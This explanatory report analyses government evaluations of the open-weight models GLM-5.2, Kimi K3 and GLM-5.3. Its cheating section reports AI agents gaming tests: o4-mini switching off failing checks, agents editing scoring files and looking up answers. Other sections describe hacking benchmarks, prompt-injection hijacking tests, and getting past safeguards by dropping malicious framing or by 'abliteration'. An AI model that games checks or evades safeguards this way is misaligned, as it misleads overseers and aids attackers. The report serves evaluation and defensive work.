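| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
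| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 is close to the American models in science and mathematics but far behind them in hacking and in rewriting programs. It leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by no more than a point or two on most benchmarks and has no lead on PortBench, where DeepSeek scored 43.8%. The clearest difference between the two is in hacking, but CAISI had only an estimate for DeepSeek on one hacking benchmark and no result on the other. The data support calling GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable" open-weight model, but hardly a stronger claim.

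### What 21.4% on ExploitBench means

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, though this is not the share of targets it broke into. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that later fixed the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. This is roughly the position of a criminal who studies a security update in order to attack people who haven't installed it.

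Most earlier benchmarks counted a crash as a success. Lee and Brumley defined 16 milestones in five stages to measure how far a model gets after the crash. The model has to reach the faulty code, make it misbehave, gain some control over V8's own memory, extend that control to memory outside V8's protected area, and finally run code of the attacker's choice. A program checks each milestone, for example by placing a random secret number in memory and testing whether the attack can retrieve it, so a model can't earn credit just by claiming success.

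CAISI reports the share of the 16 milestones that a model reached. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, which means it reached between three and four on average. A model that triggered every flaw in every way the benchmark measures, but never gained any control, would reach five and score about 31%. Mythos Preview averaged about nine.

Lee and Brumley tested GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM-5.1, which reached the faulty code for 38 of the 41 flaws, triggered 13 and gained limited control in three. It never got out of the protected area. Mythos Preview ran its own code in 18 cases. None of the eight publicly available models did so under the standard conditions, although GPT-5.5 did once when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software.

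CAISI gives the standard error of GLM-5.2's score as 0.9 percentage points, which is very likely too small. It is about what one would get by treating all 1,968 milestone results (41 flaws × 16 milestones × 3 runs) as independent. They are not independent, because a model that can't trigger a flaw can't reach the later milestones for that flaw. With only 41 flaws, the true uncertainty could easily be several times larger. That wouldn't cast doubt on the conclusion about Mythos Preview, which is 36 points ahead, but it would matter for models that are only three or four points apart.

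The results also depend on how the tester runs the benchmark. CAISI rewrote ExploitBench for its own software and turned on "nudging", in which the software prompts a model to keep working or to submit what it has. Lee and Brumley left nudging out of their main results because models respond to it differently. With nudges, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained at least limited control rose from 13 to 22. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs stopped with technical errors.

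Nudging is reasonable when testers want to know what a model could do for a persistent attacker. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which also uses ExploitBench, is about abilities that testers may miss if they end a test as soon as the model stops by itself. CAISI's scores should be closer to the model's maximum than scores obtained without nudging, but they are not directly comparable with Lee and Brumley's.

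Neither setup accounts for price, since each model gets 300 turns regardless of what a turn costs. In Lee and Brumley's tests, an average attempt cost $204 with Mythos Preview and $6.49 with GLM-5.1, so an attacker could make about 30 attempts with GLM-5.1 for the price of one with Mythos Preview. The extra attempts might help a good deal on flaws that GLM-5.1 exploits occasionally, but they would help little on flaws it can't exploit at all.

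### PortBench and the developer's claim

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar numbers of tokens. As part of its evidence, it reported scores of 81.0 for GLM-5.2 and 85.0 for Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public benchmark of command-line tasks. CAISI disagreed with Z.ai's placement, based mainly on results from PortBench, a private benchmark CAISI built.

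In PortBench, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. CAISI then runs the new version on test cases the model has not seen and records the share it passes. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. It was also well behind Opus 4.6, which had scored 60% in May and is two versions older than Opus 4.8, the model Z.ai had chosen as its upper comparison.

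Results on a private benchmark can contradict a developer's claim even when neither side made up its numbers. A model may have been trained on the tasks in a public benchmark. Developers also check public benchmarks while building a model and keep the changes that raise its scores, which can improve performance on those tests more than on other work, and they choose which results to publish. Z.ai could do none of this with PortBench because it had never seen the tasks.

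CAISI calls its private benchmark PortBench "uncontaminated", which suggests that familiarity with the public tests explains Z.ai's better results. CAISI's data support this only in part. GLM-5.2 is 19 percentage points behind Opus 4.8 on PortBench and 12 behind on the public SWE-bench Verified, but gaps in percentage points shrink near the top of a scale. Opus 4.8's odds of solving a task are about 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both benchmarks. The comparison with Opus 4.6 fits the explanation better, as its odds are 1.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on the public benchmark and 2.1 times on PortBench.

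Another possible explanation is that GLM-5.2 is weaker at long jobs, such as rewriting a whole program. Z.ai's own figures give this some support. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2 reached only half of Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks such as building a compiler. A second private benchmark of short programming tasks would help distinguish the two explanations.

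It may not matter to a buyer which is right, because either way Z.ai's claim didn't hold for unfamiliar programming work of this kind. But the buyer has to trust CAISI on that, because PortBench is private and CAISI doesn't even give the number of tasks. The standard error of 4.5 points on GLM-5.2's score suggests a fairly small set. An error of that size leaves it unclear whether GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro is better at these tasks, but it is too small to explain a gap of 19 points.

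### HijackEval

Z.ai published no results on hijacking, hacking or safeguards, so CAISI had no developer claims to check in these areas. It tested hijacking with HijackEval, a private benchmark in which the model acts as an agent in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI plants an attack in this material and records whether the agent carries out the attacker's task.

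The first part of the test uses 31 attacks that anyone can find online. There are four attacker tasks and three routes for the attack: an email, a calendar event or a document. For each model and each of the 12 combinations of task and route, CAISI tried the attacks on a development set of scenarios, picked the one that worked best, and measured its success rate on different scenarios. Using the same scenarios for both steps would have made an attack that succeeded by luck look more effective than it was. The procedure also resembles how a sensible attacker would practice before the real attempt.

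None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, though, as with any published set of attacks, Z.ai may have trained the model against them.

In the second part, an automated red-teaming system wrote new attacks tailored to each model, tried them one at a time and kept the best so far. CAISI ran the process five times per model because the number of attempts such a search needs depends partly on chance. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This is better evidence of resistance than the perfect score against old attacks. However, it covers only one attacker task and one route, so CAISI is right to say only that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust".

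CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards on and GLM-5.2 without any, so some of the American models' advantage may come from filters. A company that ran GLM-5.2 behind a good filter might narrow the gap, but HijackEval doesn't measure by how much.

### Refusing the criminal but not the exploit

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse in three ways, and the results at first seem to contradict each other.

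For the first test, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, on subjects such as sabotage and evading common defenses. CAISI gave each request an explicitly malicious or unauthorized purpose, because most hacking questions have legitimate uses and a model that answers them hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and selected the most effective one for each model, and GLM-5.2 still refused most of the time.

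The next test used ten of the ExploitBench tasks. CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, a model would complete before it refused or its filters blocked it. GLM-5.2 had refused to answer a question from a self-declared criminal, but it never refused in this test, even over hundreds of steps of work on building a working attack on a web browser.

The difference is that an ExploitBench task contains a flaw, a patch and a technical goal, but no mention of harming anyone. Security researchers do the same work to prove that a flaw is serious. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when the request lacks an "overtly malicious framing". Criminals have no reason to say what they intend, and Z.ai seems to have trained the model to respond more to stated intentions than to the danger of the work.

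A consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were also discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak, and that some found it enough to present an attack as defensive work. This is consistent with CAISI's jailbreak result, because CAISI's jailbreaks were wrapped around requests that still stated their malicious purpose, whereas the forum users left that purpose out.

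The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model does have safeguards, although SaferAI's result alone would suggest otherwise. They looked quite good in CAISI's first test, but it takes little effort to avoid triggering them.

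A filter that blocked all exploit development would also hinder defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, facing an intruder in July 2026, turned to GLM-5.2 after leading American models refused to help. The American models could not tell the defender from an attacker, according to *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays a Reuters report. CAISI counts the messages sent before a model refuses, and treats every refusal as a success for the safeguards. It has no matching test of how often a model refuses legitimate requests, so a model that refused everything would score best.

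### Why jailbreaks made the answers less detailed

A jailbroken model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful, so CAISI checked the content of the answers as well as counting how many complied. For each question, it listed relevant keywords and measured how many appeared in the answer. Even the best jailbreak tended to lower this number for GLM-5.2.

CAISI doesn't explain why, but several causes are plausible. Many jailbreaks make a model play a role or answer in an odd format, which can make the content of its answer worse. Most public jailbreaks also probably target older or more popular models. The keyword count could also fall when the model refuses both with and without the jailbreak. A polite refusal often discusses the subject and so contains some of the keywords, but if the model detects the jailbreak and refuses curtly, fewer of them appear.

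The keyword measure can therefore give credit to a refusal or to a wrong answer that contains the right terms. CAISI's third test, on sensitive biology questions, likewise measures whether the model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are accurate. GLM-5.2 answered these questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. This shows how readily the model answers, but not whether its answers could help someone poison people.

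Public jailbreaks are also a weak test of safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. CAISI used an automated system to write new attacks for the hijacking test, but its description of the jailbreak test doesn't mention one. The finding of "moderate" robustness for GLM-5.2 therefore applies only to attackers who copy jailbreaks they find online.

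Each of the 30 requests moves the result by more than three percentage points. Even if a model refused all 30, its true rate of compliance with similar requests could be as high as 10%. The sample is too small to rank two models that both usually refuse, but it can distinguish a model that usually refuses from one that usually complies, and CAISI claims little more than that.

### Which safeguards were on?

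CAISI changed the safeguards between tests, so comparing numbers from different parts of the report can be misleading. For the capability tests, it ran GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without their system-level safeguards. The American models it included in the hijacking and misuse tests had those safeguards on. GLM-5.2 had no system-level safeguards in any test.

Each choice suits its question. But an ordinary customer probably couldn't get GPT-5.5's 40.7% on ExploitBench, because the public version has filters that may intervene long before the 300th message. Anyone with enough hardware can get GLM-5.2's 21.4%. GPT-5.5 looks about twice as useful to a hacker in the table, but GLM-5.2 might well be more useful to one without special access.

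All the models kept their model-level safeguards during testing. This could have lowered GLM-5.2's hacking scores if it had refused some of the tasks. Refusals probably didn't affect its ExploitBench score, because the model worked through all ten sample tasks in the refusal test without objecting.

More importantly, CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. Anyone who has the weights can make one by training the model further or by editing the parameters that produce refusals, a method called "abliteration". CAISI acknowledges that its results are only a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Like the jailbreak figures for DeepSeek, the results matter more to a business that offers the model to customers than to a determined criminal.

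When the attacker is that determined, a model's hacking scores matter more than its safeguard scores. This is also why the delay between American and Chinese models gets so much attention. The British institute describes the delay as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix their software before anyone can download an equally capable model without the filters.

On 14 August Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks of safety testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that this time Z.ai published its own hacking results, including an ExploitBench score. Outsiders could then compare Z.ai's figure with other people's, which had been impossible for GLM-5.2.

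The two weeks did not produce strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that gains from the comparison, but CAISI also found, in its assessment of 17 September, that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee estimated that removing the model's safeguards entirely would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

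## The joint US and UK assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model together, and on 23 July published a preliminary assessment that covers only hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model, but well below the strongest American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

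### Who did what

According to UK AISI, the two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together, using access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave them. The Kimi K3 assessment mentions no access agreement with Moonshot. CAISI also runs many of its agent tests in Inspect, the British institute's software.

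The assessment credits all the work to "UK AISI / CAISI", but judging from other documents, CAISI probably ran the exploit tests and UK AISI the simulated attack, though staff from either may have helped with both. The network simulation belongs to UK AISI, which had already run GLM-5.2 through it. CAISI had adapted the exploit benchmark, ExploitBench, for its own GLM-5.2 report, and the capability score is also CAISI's method.

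The institutes ran only a "selective set" of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they do not describe. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's weights, so the institutes presumably had to use a service that someone else controlled, whereas CAISI had run GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Whoever runs such a service can see the tasks that testers send, and a developer could train its next model on them. That would be a good reason to hold back private benchmarks, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the institutes did use the network simulation, which is private.

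### Exploits

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws for which the model achieved arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps reached in the simulated network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The decimals in the first row come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A score of 32.2% means Kimi K3 reached about five of the 16 milestones for each browser flaw, while the American models reached about 12. A model that triggered every flaw without gaining any control would score about the same as Kimi K3. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

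The text of the assessment doesn't name the American models. Their average is far above the highest score on the same benchmark in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report six days earlier, which was Mythos Preview's 57.2%. Either the average includes newer models or the institutes scored the benchmark differently. As in that report, the American models ran without their system-level safeguards.

GLM-5.2's score also rose, from 21.4% in CAISI's report to 24.4% in the joint assessment, which doesn't explain why. The difference may be due to chance, since two runs of the same model rarely give identical results. The institutes may also have used a different copy of the model or counted milestones differently, for instance by crediting its best run on each flaw instead of averaging its runs. Z.ai later gave the same 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as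 coding gains accelerate*. This suggests that the higher figure isn't a mistake, although Z.ai may have copied it. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points within the joint assessment, and comparing its score with the older 21.4% would inflate that lead to 11.

### Why one benchmark gives a wide interval

CAISI also gave Kimi K3 a capability score for hacking, with a wider confidence interval than any other model's. Kimi K3's score is based only on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the other models' scores draw on several benchmarks, one of which has 285 challenges.

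As a rough estimate, if each of the 41 flaws were scored pass or fail, a score of 32% would have a standard error of √(0.32 × 0.68 / 41), or about 7 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 18% to 46%. That is roughly 115 points in either direction on CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. By the same calculation, Kimi K3 is about 330 points behind the American average and only about 65 ahead of GLM-5.2.

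The true sampling error is smaller, because ExploitBench gives partial credit. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 also attempted the same flaws, so an unusually easy or hard selection would have affected both. The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is therefore reliable. Its lead over GLM-5.2 would be slightly uncertain on this benchmark alone, but Kimi K3 also ranked higher in the network simulation.

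Testing Kimi K3 on more browser flaws would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't make the score a better measure of general hacking ability. Kimi K3's hacking ability may be as uneven as GLM-5.2's, and a test of browser exploits can't show whether it is.

### "The Last Ones"

UK AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a small corporate network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

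In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the chain. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts about a month later. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the chain.

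Kimi K3 completed the task once in ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so it doesn't show whether Kimi K3 was worse than Mythos Preview had been in April. The average number of steps is more informative because it uses all ten attempts. On that measure, Kimi K3 was about level with Opus 4.6, which was five months older.

From the one success, the institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. One success is enough to show that something is possible, and the conclusion keeps close to the conditions of the test. These conditions are generous to the attacker:

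- Nobody defends the network, and it has no defensive software.
- The model loses nothing by setting off a security alert. In a real company, an early alert might lead staff to disconnect the compromised machine.
- The designers built a complete path through the network. A real network may not have one, or may hide it among many dead ends.

Real attackers also have some advantages that the simulation leaves out. They can help the model when it gets stuck and pay for more attempts. The British institute's study of open-weight models put the cost of a full 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At DeepSeek's price, an attacker could afford many failed attempts if nobody was monitoring the network.

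The token limit also affects the results. UK AISI found in other work that raising such limits changes how capable agents seem and how fast the best models seem to improve. In the study of open-weight models, AISI said its setup probably slightly underestimated the models' abilities because it had made no special effort to improve their performance. It also noted that a model may stall because it can't hack the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan. The step count doesn't distinguish these causes, though a human could probably fix the second problem more easily.

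### A theory about the gap

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weak at hacking because it was distilled, or trained on another model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have learned a lot about programming from Fable's outputs but little about exploits.

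This is plausible, but the joint assessment barely tests it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were also closer to the American models in mathematics and science than in hacking. A developer that copied nobody but hadn't trained its model to hack could get the same pattern. Z.ai's next model showed how quickly deliberate training can change this pattern.

### GLM-5.3

Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, its August release, to find vulnerabilities by having it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. CAISI ranked it the most capable open-weight model at hacking in an assessment that Fasano and colleagues date to 17 September. Kimi K3 had held that position for about a month.

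Z.ai had reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported 54.4% on ExploitBench, where only those two scored higher among the models it tested. CAISI's finding is consistent with these figures, but it ranks GLM-5.3 among open-weight models, while Z.ai's strongest claim is that GLM-5.3 beat closed models on CyberGym.

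The two benchmarks measure different skills, finding a flaw and building a working attack, so their results don't contradict each other. According to KrASIA, Z.ai conceded that GLM-5.3 was weaker at deep exploitation. Z.ai's ExploitBench figure for GLM-5.2 matches the institutes' figure, which suggests that it scored the benchmark the same way. If so, GLM-5.3 was well ahead of Kimi K3's 32% but still about 22 points below July's average for American models.

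Other testers confirm a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute published test results on 30 October showing that GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop exploits, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This is consistent with Z.ai's reported rise from 24.4% to 54.4%. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the company's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.2 had failed all of Irregular's challenges that needed a long chain of steps. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions, which makes it less useful to criminals as well as to legitimate users.

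### Do the two governments' measurements agree?

The joint assessment can't show whether the two institutes would agree if they tested a model separately, because they published one set of results. GLM-5.2 is better evidence, since each institute tested it with different tasks and published its own verdict. Both found it similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. On the British institute's short tasks, the two models were similar at all four levels of difficulty, from technically minded novice to expert.

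The British simulations placed GLM-5.2 slightly lower, but AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulations. The result doesn't conflict with CAISI's verdict, because CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 included no simulated network.

The institutes' estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro are further apart, but they cover different skills. CAISI put the model eight months behind the American frontier across mathematics, science, software and hacking, while the British institute found it about level on short hacking tasks with a model five months older. Both institutes ranked GLM-5.2 ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at hacking.

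Kimi K3's five-month lag behind Opus 4.6 falls within the British range of four to seven months. An estimate for GLM-5.3 from outside government also roughly fits that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

A lag of about half a year is therefore fairly well supported, though the two governments' measurements are not fully independent. CAISI and UK AISI share software and have worked together for years, so both might miss the same ability. The lag may also change, even though it has been steady so far. In July, UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, and within weeks GLM-5.3 made a large jump.

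### What speed cost

CAISI took 22 days to test GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish. By then the weights had been public for a month, and Moonshot had just released a stronger model. The Kimi K3 assessment came out seven days after the model's release and four days before its weights were due. That was the last point at which a warning could have influenced Moonshot's decision to release them, although neither institute could delay it. The assessment also gave defenders a few days' notice before the planned release.

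An evaluator can get both speed and depth by publishing a quick result and following it with a full one. UK AISI intended to do this, and said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out. Moonshot then released them under a custom license, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But in late November, UK AISI's list of posts still had no such test, and NIST's list had no fuller assessment.

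The institutes updated the joint assessment on 12 August without saying what they had changed. The main figures are the same as those The Decoder reported in July. The updated text still describes the release of the weights as a future event and gives the hosting setup as the reason for the limited tests. The institutes evidently did not retest the model on downloaded weights, so the preliminary assessment has in effect become the final one.

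The joint assessment leaves out most of what CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2. For example, it doesn't show whether strangers could hijack Kimi K3 if a company gave the model access to its email. It also gives little information about safeguards. Neither model refused the hacking tasks, but GLM-5.2 did refuse most requests that stated a criminal purpose. The institutes report no test of such requests for Kimi K3, so its safeguards might be as good as GLM-5.2's or much worse.

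The assessment also doesn't say whether anyone checked how Kimi K3 completed its one successful attack. Two days before the assessment was published, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

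## Agents that cheat on tests, and guidance on measuring models

CAISI had found cheating in its own tests before the British institute's report. In December 2025, it published *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman, which describes a search of past evaluation records for agents that had got the right result in the wrong way.

### What CAISI counts as cheating

CAISI defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the test is meant to measure and how it works, so that the score is no longer a valid measurement. For example, a test of whether a model can repair software may run automated checks on the repaired program. A model can pass by switching off the failing check instead of repairing the program, as OpenAI's o4-mini did in one of CAISI's tests.

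The definition doesn't depend on what the model intended or whether it broke a rule. NIST's *Background* to the study explains that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement. Some of CAISI's instructions had been poor, so an agent could get a misleading score without breaking any rule. The instructions did not forbid agents to look up the answers to Cybench's hacking challenges online. In CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can exploit a known software vulnerability, they did not require the agent to use that vulnerability.

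CAISI divides the cases into two kinds. In "solution contamination", the agent finds information during the test that gives away the answer. In "grader gaming", it passes the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

### How CAISI searched its records

An agent's transcript records its messages, its tool use and the results. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave each one to three language models, as NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes. CAISI also gave the models a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, examples of what to flag and what to ignore, the agent's score and, where available, the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5.

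Early versions of the tool flagged too much by design, including every internet search. The staff read the flagged transcripts and refined the list, paying particular attention to cases where the reviewers disagreed. Giving the reviewers the intended solutions helped a lot, because they had been mistaking legitimate ways of finding a hidden answer for cheating.

People checked every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported. The tool may have missed others, so CAISI presents its rates as lower bounds:

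| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code in which someone had already fixed the fault | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the checks without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

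These averages hide large differences between models. According to NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations*, five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. All five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini. They raised its score by about one percentage point, which is enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

The CVE-Bench cheating rate is a share of all attempts, including failures, so cheating makes up a larger share of the apparent successes. If the models appeared to succeed in 20% of attempts, for instance, cheating would account for nearly a quarter of those successes. CAISI's version had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in some of them.

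Unsuccessful cheating was much more common. Every model in the Cybench analysis tried to guess an answer at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, agents edited the files used to check their work, but this failed because the scoring system restores those files before scoring. The low rates of successful cheating therefore depended a good deal on how the tests were built, and could have been much higher on a carelessly built test.

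Other evaluators had already found similar behavior. METR saw models modify scoring code in January 2025. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found models looking up benchmark answers on Hugging Face, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked the site. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more. CAISI likewise expects cheating may become a larger threat as models improve. The cheating rates CAISI measured come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current models.

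### How cheating differs from contamination

"Contamination" usually means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data. CAISI uses "solution contamination" to mean that the agent finds the answer during the test, which can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model.

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks. If it also remembers the answers to ten others from training, it scores 70. On 100 new tasks of the same difficulty, it would score about 60. Another model with the same ability might also score 70 by using a flaw in the scoring program to pass ten tasks it can't solve. New tasks wouldn't correct that model's score if their scoring program had the same flaw.

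The two problems also leave different evidence. When an agent looks up an answer or disables a check, a reviewer can usually find it in the transcript. A model that has memorized an answer may just give it, perhaps with plausible reasoning, and look the same as a model that worked it out. Testers therefore have to look for contamination indirectly, for example by comparing results on old and new questions.

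Keeping tasks private, as CAISI does with PortBench, protects against contamination and makes answers harder to find online, but it does little against grader gaming. CAISI's CVE-Bench included private tasks and still had the highest rate of successful cheating in the study. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent all cheating either. In one Cybench task, agents found the answer in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left accessible to them.

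Cheating can also make comparisons between models unfair. If two models are equally capable but only one exploits loopholes, that one gets the higher score. A buyer who chooses by score would then get the model more likely to switch off a failing check in the buyer's own software.

### Closing the loopholes

After the study, CAISI decided to run its coding tests entirely offline, according to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. In its hacking tests, agents may install software packages and visit approved websites.

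The stricter rule would be a mistake for hacking tests. Agents had also used the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation or consult a database of factored numbers for cryptography challenges. Real attackers have these resources too, so a test without them might underestimate how much a model could help an attacker.

CAISI also rewrote its instructions. In the old CVE-Bench prompt, it told models they would "fail the interview" if they looked up more about the vulnerability. It now lets them download and inspect the software's source code, as a human researcher would, but forbids them to look for analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made attacks. It also warns them that crashing the server by some other means counts as a failure. Other measures include removing leaked answers, repairing weak target servers, and adding hidden checks that an agent can't prepare for.

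Evaluators still have to enforce the rules. CAISI suggests discarding attempts in which a model cheated if they are rare, and having another model automatically mark them as failures if they are common. Both methods are imperfect because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly without it. Closing the loophole and running the task again would show whether the model could, but this takes more work.

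Finally, CAISI proposes that benchmark designers specify which tools and websites agents may use. CAISI had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, so the scores were not strictly comparable. It discovered the difference only by reading the other evaluators' published transcripts.

CAISI also encouraged evaluators to publish transcripts or, if they can't, to describe how they reviewed them. It has not always followed this advice itself, for example in the joint assessment of Kimi K3.

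### The draft guidance on benchmarks

On 30 January 2026, CAISI published a draft of more general, voluntary advice, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organizations that build, test or use AI systems, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't answer every question about a system, but considers them especially useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money.

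The draft divides an evaluation into three stages. Its recommendations would apply, for example, to a company that wants a model to answer customers' emails.

The company would first decide what it wants to find out, then choose benchmarks that measure it. A high score on graduate-level science questions would be little help. The company might care about average performance, but if a bad answer could cost a customer a lot of money, it might also want to know the worst the model is likely to do. The draft calls testing for worst-case behavior an "emerging" practice.

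In the next stage, the company would design and run the test. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's principles for this stage are comparability, external validity (whether the results carry over to real use), cost control, and getting the model to perform well. These principles can conflict. Giving every model the same instructions makes comparison simple, but those instructions may suit one model better than another. GLM-5.2, for instance, did better in mathematics with its developer's own formatting prompt.

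The draft therefore recommends that evaluators document their settings, including how many times the model attempts each question, and consider how sensitive the results are to the wording of the prompt. It also recommends tracking results and looking for bugs. The cheating study illustrates why, because reading transcripts can reveal broken tools as well as successes achieved by cheating.

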